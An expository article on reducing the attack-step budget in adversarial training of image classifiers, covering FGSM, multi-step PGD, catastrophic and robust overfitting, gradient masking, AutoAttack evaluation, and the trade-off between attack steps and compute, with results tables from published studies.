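# Few-step, curriculum and adaptive attack budgets in adversarial training

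## Adversarial training and the cost of its inner loop

Adversarial training trains a neural network, usually an image classifier, to resist small input changes designed to cause errors. Before each weight update, an attack alters the training images to push the network towards a wrong answer, and the network then learns from the altered images with their correct labels. The attack is called the inner loop because it is a small optimisation that runs inside the training loop. It usually takes about ten times as much computation as the learning itself, so most attempts to reduce the computation try to shorten the inner loop.

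### Adversarial examples and the radius

An adversarial example is an input that a classifier gets wrong because someone has deliberately changed it very slightly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) demonstrated this on GoogLeNet, an image classifier. Changing each pixel by no more than the smallest bit of an 8-bit image was enough to change the label.

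Their explanation is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a unit multiplies n inputs by weights of average magnitude m and adds up the results. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by εmn. Even a small colour picture has thousands of inputs, so the sum can change a lot although each input moves by only ε. Random noise of the same size changes the sum much less because its effects tend to cancel. Training on noise hardly helps either. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of attacked images, and a network trained on random ±ε noise still misclassified 86.2%. Training on attacked images reduced the figure to 17.9%. The attack therefore has to use the gradient, which takes extra computation.

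The standard rule limits the attacker to a radius, ε, which is the largest change allowed to any of a pixel's three colour values. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual radius is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the aim of adversarial training into one formula:

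$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and δ the change to the image. L is the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The inner problem is to find the change within the radius that makes the loss largest for one image, with the weights fixed. The outer problem is to find weights that make this worst-case loss small on average over the data. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to work from 2015, a little before the formula became well known.

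If the inner maximum is small enough for an image, no change within the radius can make the network misclassify it. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a network of practical size. An attack instead finds some δ with a high loss, which is no higher than the true maximum. Training against a weak attack therefore minimises an underestimate. Whether a shorter inner loop is worthwhile depends on how far the underestimate falls below the true maximum, and on whether training widens that gap.

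Danskin's theorem, a classical result, implies that the gradient of the loss at the worst-case image gives a valid direction in which to improve the weights. The theorem assumes a smooth function and an exact maximiser, and neither assumption holds for deep networks. Mądry and colleagues used these gradients anyway and saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily during training. This is evidence that an approximate maximiser can be good enough, but it doesn't show how close the approximation must be.

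### One step and K steps

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues is the cheapest serious attempt at the inner problem. Pretend that the loss is linear near the image, so that a change δ raises it by δ multiplied by the gradient. The best δ within the radius then pushes every pixel to the limit, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative:

$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}} = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

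For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the FGSM perturbation is exactly the worst case. For a deep network it is only an approximation, which becomes less accurate as the radius grows because the loss is nonlinear. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, a 2016 paper on stronger attacks, describes FGSM as "designed to be *fast*, rather than optimal".

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the one long step with K shorter ones and takes a fresh gradient each time. PGD-K starts from a random point and repeats one update K times:

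$$\delta^{0} \sim \text{Uniform}(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon), \qquad \delta^{t+1} = \text{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size α is the distance each pixel moves in one attack step. The projection clips any change that exceeds the allowed radius. If the radius is 8/255 and a pixel already 7/255 above its original value moves up another 2/255, the projection brings it back from 9/255 to 8/255. The random start keeps the attack from relying on the gradient at the clean image, which may point in an unhelpful direction. It also gives the network different altered versions of the same image over the course of training. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in using several starts per image during training, since the next visit to the image brings a new start anyway. Repeated starts are useful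 in testing, where the attacker needs only one success.

Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with seven PGD steps of size 2/255 at radius 8/255. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, used ten steps of the same size. Below, "the full attack" means PGD-10. There is some evidence that such an attack comes close to the highest loss that gradient-based attacks can find. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images, the end points lay far apart but had very similar losses.

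### Counting gradient passes

A gradient pass is one forward run through the network to compute the loss and one backward run to compute the loss's gradient. Ordinary training uses one pass each time it visits an image. In adversarial training, each attack step takes one pass, and the weight update takes another at the finished adversarial image. Training with PGD-K therefore takes K + 1 passes per visit, which is 8 for PGD-7 and 11 for PGD-10. FGSM has one attack step, so it takes 2. The steps of one attack can't run in parallel, because each starts where the last one ended.

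Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better than Free*, round the training time of PGD-K to K times that of ordinary training, but their timings are closer to K + 1. An epoch, in which the method goes through the whole training set once, took 25.36 seconds with FGSM and 104.94 with PGD-7, compared with 13.08 for a method that makes only one forward and backward pass each time it visits an image. The extra pass matters most when there are few attack steps, and it is needed even with no attack. Going from ten steps to five reduces the passes per visit from 11 to 6, a saving of 45%. If the number of steps varies between images or epochs, the average number of passes per visit is the average number of steps plus one. These counts are per visit, so a method that needs more epochs loses part of its saving.

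### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training takes 2 passes against 11, but for years it seemed not to work. Mądry and colleagues found that at large radii it gave networks no robustness against PGD. Wong and colleagues retested it on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255 and a severe test attack, PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts. FGSM training from the unaltered image gave 85.18% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% robust accuracy, the share of test images classified correctly under attack. Starting the single step from a random point within the radius raised robust accuracy to 44.01%. Lengthening that step to 10/255 raised it further to 46.06%, but a step of 16/255 brought it back to 0.00%. Training with PGD-7 and the same speed-ups reached 50.69%.

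The zeros come from a collapse in the middle of training, which Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Within a couple of epochs, a reasonably robust network loses all its robustness to PGD, even on the training images, while its accuracy against FGSM stays high or even jumps. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) plots a run in which the collapse came near epoch 13. The paper defines catastrophic overfitting as overfitting to whatever weak attack the training uses, and it produces the collapse with a second one-step attack as well as FGSM. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, calls the problem more prevalent in single-step training, which leaves open that it can also occur with two or three steps.

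The training loss can stay low while the network's robustness collapses. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) had pointed out that the one-step objective has two different solutions. In one, no nearby image has a high loss, and the network is robust. In the other, high-loss images exist but the single step no longer finds them. Both solutions give a low training loss, and a flexible enough network can end up in either. Wong and colleagues suspected that the attacks vary too little, since FGSM from a zero start moves each pixel by exactly −ε, 0 or +ε, and the network may become robust only at those values. PGD attacks on their collapsed models did end up between those values more often. Consistent with this, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that after the collapse a short step along the FGSM direction fools the network more readily than the full step. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement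 of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports an early sign of the collapse, which is that a few attacked training images already have a lower loss after the attack than before it.

Researchers have not agreed on a cause, and papers are still proposing new explanations. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), for example, groups the collapse with backdoor attacks, where a network learns to react to a planted trigger. A random start does not reliably prevent the collapse. When Rice and colleagues used the recommended step size of 10/255 on a longer training schedule, the collapse recurred, and they had to reduce the step to 7/255. Detecting the collapse takes little compute. A five-step PGD attack is run on one batch of training images after each epoch, and training stops if robust accuracy plunges.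 Stopping in time raised the zero-start version's robust accuracy to 38.86%.

### Robust overfitting

Robustness can also decline, more slowly, when training uses the full attack. Rice and colleagues repeated the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and tracked the test error under PGD-10. The error fell to a low of 43.2% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even as the robust error on the training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting.

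Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden failure against attacks stronger than the training attack, and it shows on the training images. Robust overfitting is a gradual failure to generalize robustness to new images, even against the training attack, so it shows only on held-out images. A network trained with FGSM can have robust overfitting even if it never has catastrophic overfitting. The causes may overlap. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) argues that in both cases the network forgets features that several classes share.

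Robust overfitting complicates comparisons between training methods, because using the best checkpoint of a network instead of the last raises robust accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Rice and colleagues found that plain PGD training, stopped early, matched the 43.4% robust error published for TRADES, a method with a different loss that had looked like a substantial advance. Comparing one method at its peak with another at the end of training is therefore a poor test of either method.

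### Gradient masking and the choice of test attack

A network masks its gradients when the gradient at an image doesn't point usefully towards nearby adversarial examples. Gradient attacks then fail and the network appears robust, although a better attack could still find those examples. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) calls this one of the most common reasons why a defence seems to work and later breaks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of those completely and one partially. They judged that PGD adversarial training did not rely on gradient masking.

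Warning signs of gradient masking include one-step attacks that beat multi-step ones, random search that succeeds where gradients fail, and a larger radius that doesn't help the attacker. A network that has undergone catastrophic overfitting does not show the first sign, since PGD is far more effective against it than FGSM. Its gradients are masked against the full-length single step, but PGD gets around this by recomputing the gradient after a shorter step. Training with three-step PGD might similarly leave a weakness that a three-step test would miss. The test attack therefore has to be stronger than the training attack, and robust accuracy can't be interpreted without knowing which attack was used. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

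Even a long PGD attack can flatter a network. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame its fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero and PGD has nothing to follow. Multiplying all the network's output scores by a large constant has this effect without changing a single decision. Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed suite of four attacks that needs no tuning:

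- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, a version of PGD that starts with steps of 2ε and halves them, returning to the best point so far, when progress stalls;
- Auto-PGD on a loss built from differences between output scores, divided by their spread so that rescaling has no effect, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, an existing attack of a different design, also aimed at nine wrong classes;
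- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

The first three attacks in AutoAttack run for 100 iterations each. Croce and Hein applied the suite to more than 50 networks from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure in all but two cases, and more than 10% lower for 13 networks. They offer AutoAttack as a minimal test, which is right because any attack gives only an upper bound on a network's robustness.

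### Four ways to spend fewer steps

A test like this runs once, on a finished network, whereas the inner loop runs every time training visits an image. Wong and colleagues concluded from their FGSM results that the attack in the inner loop need not be strong. The collapse occurs at 2 passes and the full method uses 11, so there are four ways to look for savings between them.

- **Fewer steps for all images.** The attack takes two or three steps from the first epoch to the last.
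- **Fewer steps early on.** Training starts with a weak attack and adds steps as the network learns to resist it. Bai and colleagues describe curriculum adversarial training in these terms.
- **Fewer steps once the attack succeeds.** Friendly adversarial training stops the attack at or soon after the point where the network misclassifies the image, so the altered image stays near the boundary between classes.
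- **Fewer steps on some images.** Each image gets its own budget, and the long attacks go where they seem likely to make a difference.

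## Attack strength and what an extra step buys

These methods all save computation by removing attack steps, so their drawbacks depend on what the missing steps would have added. The usual argument for keeping the steps is that a stronger training attack produces a more robust network. But "stronger" can mean at least four things, and a change that strengthens an attack in one sense can fail to strengthen it, or even weaken it, in another.

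### Four meanings of strength

The step count K determines how many passes the attack needs. Reach, K times the step size α, is the furthest a pixel can move from where the attack starts, which happens only if every step moves it in the same direction. The full attack takes ten steps of 2/255, so its reach is 20/255, two and a half times the usual radius. The loss attained is the loss at the point where the attack ends. The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) measures how close that point is to a stationary point of the loss. The radius ε is part of the task definition. Enlarging it gives the attack more room without requiring extra passes.

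An attack with more steps can be weaker if each step is too small. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) revisits an odd result on tabular cybersecurity data, where ten-step PGD was a weaker attack than single-step FGSM. The paper keeps the ten steps and tests five step sizes from 0.005 to 0.10. PGD became stronger as the step size grew, and it beat FGSM from about 0.05 upward. At a step size of 0.01, ten steps can move a value by at most 0.1, whereas FGSM moves it by the whole radius in one step.

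The number of steps an attack needs also depends on the radius, so a five-step attack can be thorough at a small radius but weak at a larger one. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes a small-radius variant of adversarial training that needed only three to five PGD steps, where the standard method used ten. On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, 100 epochs took 2.14 hours instead of 3.10.

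The loss an attack reaches doesn't measure how often it succeeds. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) runs a 20-step PGD attack at a radius of 0.1 on an ordinary network and on two adversarially trained ones, with training radii of 0.1 and 0.2. The average loss rose in much the same way for the two robust networks, but they differed clearly in when each image was first misclassified. Misclassifications began at steps throughout the attack for the network trained at 0.1, while many images survived all 20 steps on the network trained at 0.2.

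### A loss on which one full step fails

A toy image with two pixels shows why later steps can matter. Let a and b be the changes to the two pixels, let the radius be 1, and let the loss be

$$L(a,b) = a + 0.5b - 1.5ab$$

The gradient is (1 − 1.5b, 0.5 − 1.5a). At the unaltered image, (0, 0), it equals (1, 0.5). Both components are positive, so FGSM raises both pixels by the full radius and moves the image to (1, 1). The loss there is 1 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0, the same as before the attack.

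Steps of 0.5 from the same starting point do much better:

| Steps taken | Position (a, b) | Loss | Gradient at this position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 0.5) |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.375 | (0.25, −0.25) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, −1) |
| 3 | (1, −0.5) | 1.5 | (1.75, −1) |
| 4 | (1, −1) | 2 | (2.5, −1) |

The first step moves in the same direction as FGSM. The second gradient is negative for b, so the attack reverses direction on that pixel and keeps lowering it. From the third step on, the gradient would push a beyond 1, but the projection keeps it at 1. The final loss of 2 is the maximum over the allowed square. The loss is linear in each pixel when the other is fixed, so the maximum must be at a corner, and the other three corners have losses of 0, 1 and −3.

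The term −1.5ab causes all of this. It gives the loss curvature, so the gradient changes from point to point. Raising b increases the loss only while a is below 1/3, but FGSM uses only the gradient at (0, 0), which doesn't show this limit. Without the term, the loss would be a + 0.5b and the gradient would be (1, 0.5) everywhere. One full step would then reach (1, 1) with a loss of 1.5, the highest possible, and a second step would not increase it.

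The example also separates the effect of step count from that of reach. Two steps of 0.5 and four steps of 0.25 both have a reach of 1 and end at (1, 0) with a loss of 1, so the two extra steps gain nothing. Four steps of 0.5 have twice the reach and attain a loss of 2. The attack needs the extra reach because it first moves b the wrong way and then has to bring it back across most of the square.

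However, a long reach does not guarantee that the attack finds the maximum. With steps of 1, the attack jumps from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where both parts of the gradient are negative, so the next step returns it to (0, 0) and the cycle repeats. A hundred such steps have a reach of 100 but leave the loss at 0. A lucky starting point can avoid this problem. From (0.5, 0), a single step of 1 reaches the maximum.

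In a real network, the curvature changes as the weights change, and the attack used in training affects how it changes. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* found that one-step training makes the linear approximation worse. Adversarial images built on a network trained this way also fooled other networks less often, even undefended ones. So a loss that is close enough to linear for a one-step attack at the start of training may not stay that way.

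### Where extra steps stop strengthening the attack

On real images, an attack with a few steps achieves most of the success of one with many. Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2020), in *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples*, measured this on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they attacked one ordinary and one adversarially trained network with n steps of size ε/n, so the steps' total length always equalled the perturbation radius ε. They divided the resulting error rate by the error rate under the 30-step attack, and this ratio levelled off at around five steps for all six networks.

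Liu and colleagues compared attacks with different step counts on finished networks, but did not train a network at each step count. They concluded that training with about five steps should work as well as training with 30. That follows only if two attacks that fool a finished network equally often would also train equally robust networks.

Their second experiment fixed the step size and ran the attack for up to 30 steps. On the adversarially trained networks, the ratio rose steeply to about 0.8 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 0.9 on CIFAR-10, then increased slowly. The slowdown began at about step 10 for the first two datasets, where the step size was ε/10, and step 7 for CIFAR-10, where it was ε/7. At these steps the attack's reach first equals the radius. Until then, each step allows larger perturbations, but later steps can only correct earlier errors.

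*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) offers a reason why late steps gain so little. When no change within the radius fools the network, PGD with a fixed step size often falls into a cycle, as it does in the toy example with steps of 1. Most images that PGD flips need far fewer steps than the maximum allowed. The paper's attack detects cycles and stops attacking those images. On several ImageNet networks, it often needed about a tenth of the usual iterations, with no loss of strength.

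Evaluators use the same pattern. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cuts the steps in AutoAttack's gradient attacks from 100 to 40, on the grounds that vulnerable images usually fail early and more steps rarely change the outcome for robust ones. This is sensible for a quick test, though it may miss a few late failures.

### Training with 1 to 16 steps

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, measured the effect of extra attack steps in training on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. They trained a 28-layer network at each step count, once with CIFAR-10 alone and once with 500,000 additional unlabelled images, and tested every network in the same way. The test attack combined the two Auto-PGD attacks from AutoAttack, at 100 steps and five restarts each, with a third attack of 200 steps and ten restarts.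 All accuracies below are percentages.

| K | Passes per visit | Step size | Reach | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra images | Robust, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10/255 | 10/255 | 70.31 | 33.48 | 76.64 | 41.79 |
| 2 | 3 | 5/255 | 10/255 | 87.84 | 47.75 | 92.34 | 53.93 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.5/255 | 10/255 | 87.98 | 47.91 | 91.80 | 55.49 |
| 8 | 9 | 1.8/255 | 14.3/255 | 86.32 | 50.05 | 90.99 | 57.93 |
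| 10 | 11 | 1.8/255 | 17.9/255 | 84.85 | 50.80 | 90.93 | 58.41 |
| 16 | 17 | 1.8/255 | 28.6/255 | 85.90 | 51.31 | 90.73 | 58.87 |

The second step adds by far the most, more than 14 points without the extra images. Some of that gap probably reflects catastrophic overfitting. Gowal and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. The one-step checkpoint had a clean accuracy of only 70.31%, so it probably came from early in training, before a collapse.

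Without the extra images, Gowal and colleagues report gains of 2.59 points from 4 to 8 steps, 0.75 from 8 to 10 and 0.51 from 10 to 16, although their own table shows a first gain of 2.14. With either figure, the average gain per added step falls from at least half a point between 4 and 8 steps to less than a tenth of a point between 10 and 16. The gain from 10 to 16 steps is also hard to distinguish from chance, because ten repeats of the 10-step setting had a spread of ±0.23 points and the 16-step result is the better of only two runs.

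The step-size rule further complicates the comparison. Gowal and colleagues set α to 1.25ε/K but never let it fall below 0.007, or about 1.8/255. Reach therefore stays at 10/255 up to four steps and then grows, so the gain from 4 to 8 steps reflects both more steps and a longer reach. Among the multi-step attacks, only those with 2 and 4 steps have the same reach. Going from 2 to 4 steps gains 0.16 points without the extra images, which is within the spread, and 1.56 points with them, which is well outside it.

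The robustness gained from extra steps comes partly at the expense of clean accuracy, which is about three points lower at ten steps than at two. The same passes could instead be used to train for more epochs. In another experiment with CIFAR-10 alone, Gowal and colleagues kept the ten-step attack and halved the training from 200 epochs to 100. This took 1,100 passes per image and gave 49.89% robust accuracy, while the four-step attack over 200 epochs took 1,000 passes and gave 47.91%. In this setup, halving the number of passes by training for half as long lost less robustness than doing so by using fewer steps, although clean accuracy was lower, at 84.30% against 87.98%. The advantage disappears with a smaller budget. Fifty epochs with ten steps gave 47.25% robust accuracy, slightly below the 47.75% from 200 epochs with two steps, and clean accuracy was nine points lower.

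These figures date from 2020 and come from a single kind of network. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* lists a 94-layer network at the top of the public CIFAR-10 ranking in 2026. The accuracies in the table are out of date by comparison, and the point at which extra attack steps bring diminishing returns may also have changed.

### A 2025 sweep on long-tailed data

A newer sweep, in *TAET* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), goes up to 40 attack steps. The networks were trained on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, in which some classes have far more images than others. The TAET method trains without any attack for the first 40 of its 100 epochs, then uses PGD with a loss that gives weak classes more weight.

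| K | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78.86 | 22.70 | 19.77 | 54 |
| 10 | 74.25 | 35.11 | 31.17 | 85 |
| 20 | 73.27 | 36.62 | 31.36 | not given |
| 30 | 73.24 | 37.55 | 33.17 | 208 |
| 40 | 73.89 | 36.43 | 32.20 | 270 |

Using more than ten steps helps little, as in the 2020 sweep. Going from 10 to 30 steps raised accuracy under AutoAttack by two points but made each epoch almost two and a half times as long, and accuracy dropped again at 40 steps. Wang and colleagues recommend ten steps as the practical compromise.

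The fall of more than 11 points from ten steps to five is much larger than any change Gowal and colleagues saw between ten steps and two. The five-step attack may have been unable to move pixels far enough. The stated step size is 2/255, but the ten-step row matches the 1/255 row of a separate step-size table in every column. If the whole sweep used 1/255, the five-step attack, which starts almost exactly at the unaltered image, could move a pixel by only about 5/255 and would never have come near the 8/255 limit. The network would in effect have trained at a smaller radius, which would also explain its higher clean accuracy. In that case, the drop reflects how far the attack could move pixels and is weak evidence about whether five well-sized steps are enough.

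Increasing the step size from 1/255 to 3/255 raised accuracy under PGD by about one point. The table of step sizes shows a larger gain under AutoAttack, from 31.17% to 37.74%, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that larger steps help. The 37.74% is suspicious because the same network scored only 36.20% under PGD, and AutoAttack is normally the harder test.

### Does a stronger training attack give a more robust network?

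In *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, Wang and Zhang (2018) compared training on CIFAR-10 with the usual seven attack steps of 2/255 and with two steps of 8/255. The two-step attack was weaker, leaving the seven-step network with 53.0% accuracy, compared with 51.2% under the seven-step attack. But training with it worked nearly as well. The two-step network scored 46.2% under PGD-100 and the seven-step network 47.2%, with almost identical clean accuracy. The steps add up to a similar maximum distance in both attacks, 16/255 for two steps and 14/255 for seven, so the five extra steps raised accuracy under PGD-100 by one point. AutoAttack, which did not exist in 2018, might have shown a wider gap.

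Wang and Zhang suggested that robustness depends less on the strength of the attack than on how flat the loss is around each image. The average squared size of the gradient was 395.0 for an undefended network and 3.8 for an adversarially trained one. This fits their idea but does not show that flatness causes robustness, and gradient masking can also make gradients small.

Liu and colleagues trained with 30 PGD steps from a random start and increased the step size from ε/30 to ε/10, which raised the attack's reach (step count times step size) from ε to 3ε. On Fashion-MNIST, the network trained with the shortest reach could be significantly worse. They suspect that the random start may move a pixel in an unhelpful direction and leave the attack too little reach to undo it. A pixel that starts at one edge of the allowed range needs a reach of 2ε to get to the other.

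A larger training radius also makes the attack stronger. When Gowal and colleagues raised the radius from 8/255 to 9.6/255 and still tested at 8/255, robust accuracy rose from 50.80% to 51.81%. This is about twice the gain from increasing the number of steps from 10 to 16, and it requires no extra passes. With the additional images, the gain was only 0.36 points. With the TRADES loss, a larger radius helped when training without these images but hurt when they were included.

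The premise can also fail outright. Evaluators often attack with the margin loss, the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score, because it tends to find more errors than cross-entropy. Gowal and colleagues used it in the training attack and kept cross-entropy for the weight update. Robust accuracy fell from 50.80% to 48.79%, and from 58.41% to 55.18% with the additional images. The same networks did slightly better than the standard ones against a weaker test, PGD-40 on the margin loss, which suggests that the change led to some gradient masking.

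Choices outside the attack can matter more than its strength or number of steps. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained 152-layer networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using the same 30-step attack throughout. A network trained only on attacked images kept 39.2% accuracy under a 2,000-step PGD attack aimed at random wrong classes, while one trained on both attacked and clean images kept 20.9%. They traced the difference to batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals using averages over each batch. In the mixed network, those averages combined two very different kinds of image. With separate averages for clean and attacked images, the mixed network reached 38.3%, a gain of more than 17 points.

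## Training with two or three attack steps

In the sweep by Gowal and colleagues, the second attack step added more than 14 points of robust accuracy, about four times as much as the next 14 steps together. PGD-2 and PGD-3 are therefore an obvious compromise. They take 3 and 4 gradient passes each time the model trains on an image, compared with 2 for FGSM and 11 for the full attack. But part of the second step's gain probably came from avoiding catastrophic overfitting, which a second step doesn't always do.

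### Step size, reach and starting point

PGD-2 applies the PGD update twice, computing the second gradient at the point where the first step ended. PGD-3 adds a third step in the same way. The weight update then uses the final image.

With so few steps, the attack is sensitive to the step size α. *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses ε/2 for two steps and ε/4 for four, so the steps can move a pixel by at most ε in both cases. It takes the two-step setting from *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020). Also with two steps, Gowal and colleagues used a step size of 5/255, and Wang and Zhang used the full ε of 8/255. The full attack's step size of 2/255 would be too small here, since three such steps move a pixel by at most 6/255.

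Small steps are a bigger problem when the attack starts from a random point. Suppose a pixel's starting perturbation is drawn uniformly from −8/255 to +8/255, and both gradients point upwards. Two steps of ε/2 raise the pixel by 8/255 unless the projection stops it first. It falls short of the limit if it started below its original value, and its average final perturbation over all starts is 6/255. Steps of 5/255 raise that average to about 6.9/255, and steps of 8/255 take every such pixel to the limit.

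Starting from the unaltered image avoids the shortfall but makes the attacks less varied. After two steps of ε/2, each pixel has changed by −ε, 0 or +ε (unless a gradient is exactly zero), and the change is 0 where the two gradients had opposite signs.

### Why the second gradient matters

After a small first step δ¹ from the unaltered image, the new gradient is approximately

$$\nabla_x L(x+\delta^{1}) \approx g + H\delta^{1}$$

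where g is the gradient at the unaltered image and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature of the loss. If the loss is linear, H is zero and the second gradient repeats the first. If the loss is curved, the term Hδ¹ can outweigh g for some pixels, and the second step moves those pixels back.

In the two-pixel example in the previous section, g is (1, 0.5), and a first step of (0.5, 0.5) makes Hδ¹ equal to (−0.75, −0.75). This reverses the gradient for b, so PGD-2 ends with a loss of 1 and FGSM with a loss of 0.

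This difference affects what the network learns, because a weight update directly reduces the loss only at the image that the attack found. With FGSM, that image has the same loss as the clean one in the example, so the update does not directly reduce the high losses elsewhere in the square. Worse, training can reduce the training loss by bending the loss surface downwards near the FGSM end point, which adds the curvature that makes FGSM fail. This shortcut is less effective with PGD-2, because the bend changes the second gradient and the attack turns towards an image with a higher loss. The update then reduces the loss there.

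PGD-2 does not rule out every such shortcut. The highest loss in the example is 2, at (1, −1), and PGD-2 gets only halfway there. A flexible enough network could have a low loss wherever the two-step attack tends to end, and therefore a low two-step training loss, but a high loss somewhere else. Training is less likely to reach such weights than weights that defeat a single step, because more conditions have to hold at once.

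*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) provides indirect evidence that extra steps reduce curvature. It uses interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest value each unit can take, to compute an upper limit on the worst-case loss. The limit is tighter when the network is close to linear around the image. On CIFAR-10, it fell as the number of training attack steps rose. As the radius grew, the limit rose for N-FGSM, a single-step method with extra noise, but fell for PGD-5 and PGD-10. The multi-step comparison starts at five steps, so it doesn't show how much of the effect a second step would bring.

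### What PGD-2 keeps, and in how many minutes

Jia and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 110 epochs with each of several methods and timed the runs on a single GPU. They tested both the checkpoint with the best accuracy under PGD-10 and the final checkpoint. Accuracies are percentages, and clean accuracy is for the best checkpoint.

| Training attack | Passes per visit | Clean | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last | Minutes |
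|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 2 | 73.81 | 37.07 | 0.00 | 51 |
| PGD-2 | 3 | 86.28 | 44.47 | 44.14 | 77 |
| PGD-4 | 5 | 86.15 | 45.11 | 44.60 | 119 |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 82.32 | 48.68 | 48.93 | 265 |
| FGSM, learned start | 3, plus a small second network | 84.86 | 48.50 | 47.91 | 83 |

Training time is roughly proportional to the number of passes per visit, at 24 to 26 minutes for each pass in the first four rows. PGD-2 kept 91% of the ten-step network's robust accuracy in 29% of the time. It lost almost none of that accuracy by the end of training, whereas random-start FGSM collapsed completely.

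Going from PGD-2 to PGD-4 added only 0.64 points, while going from PGD-4 to PGD-10 added 3.57. This is odd, because extra steps usually bring diminishing returns. A likely reason is that the attacks differ in reach, the total distance their steps can move a pixel. The two-step and four-step attacks have a reach of only ε, while the ten-step attack, for which Jia and colleagues follow Rice and colleagues, has a reach of 2.5ε. Gowal and colleagues also found almost no gain from two steps to four at equal reach when they trained on CIFAR-10 alone. So the table probably understates what a well-tuned two-step attack can do.

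The last row shows the method that Jia and colleagues propose. It computes the gradient at the clean image, then feeds the gradient's sign and the image to a three-layer network that outputs a starting point for the attack. One FGSM step from that point produces the training image. The three-layer network is trained to maximize the resulting loss and is updated once for every 20 classifier updates. The attack uses two gradients, as PGD-2 does, but the method came within 0.2 points of PGD-10 at the best checkpoint.

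Jia and colleagues attribute their method's advantage over PGD-2 to its more varied starting points. Their PGD-2 uses a fixed step along the sign of the first gradient, which leaves few possible values for each pixel. An ablation partly supports this explanation. When the small network received only the gradient sign, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.26%, nearly the same as with PGD-2. When it received only the image, training collapsed, with 0.00% at the last checkpoint. With both inputs, robust accuracy was 48.52%. But the learned start also lets the attack begin anywhere within the radius, so some of the gain could come from greater reach. A PGD-2 run with longer steps would have helped separate the two explanations.

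Two-step training also compares well with attempts to fix single-step training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion keep the single step but add a penalty when gradients at nearby points differ. In tests by Jia and colleagues, this method took 178 minutes, more than twice as long as PGD-2, and reached 43.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, one percentage point lower than PGD-2.

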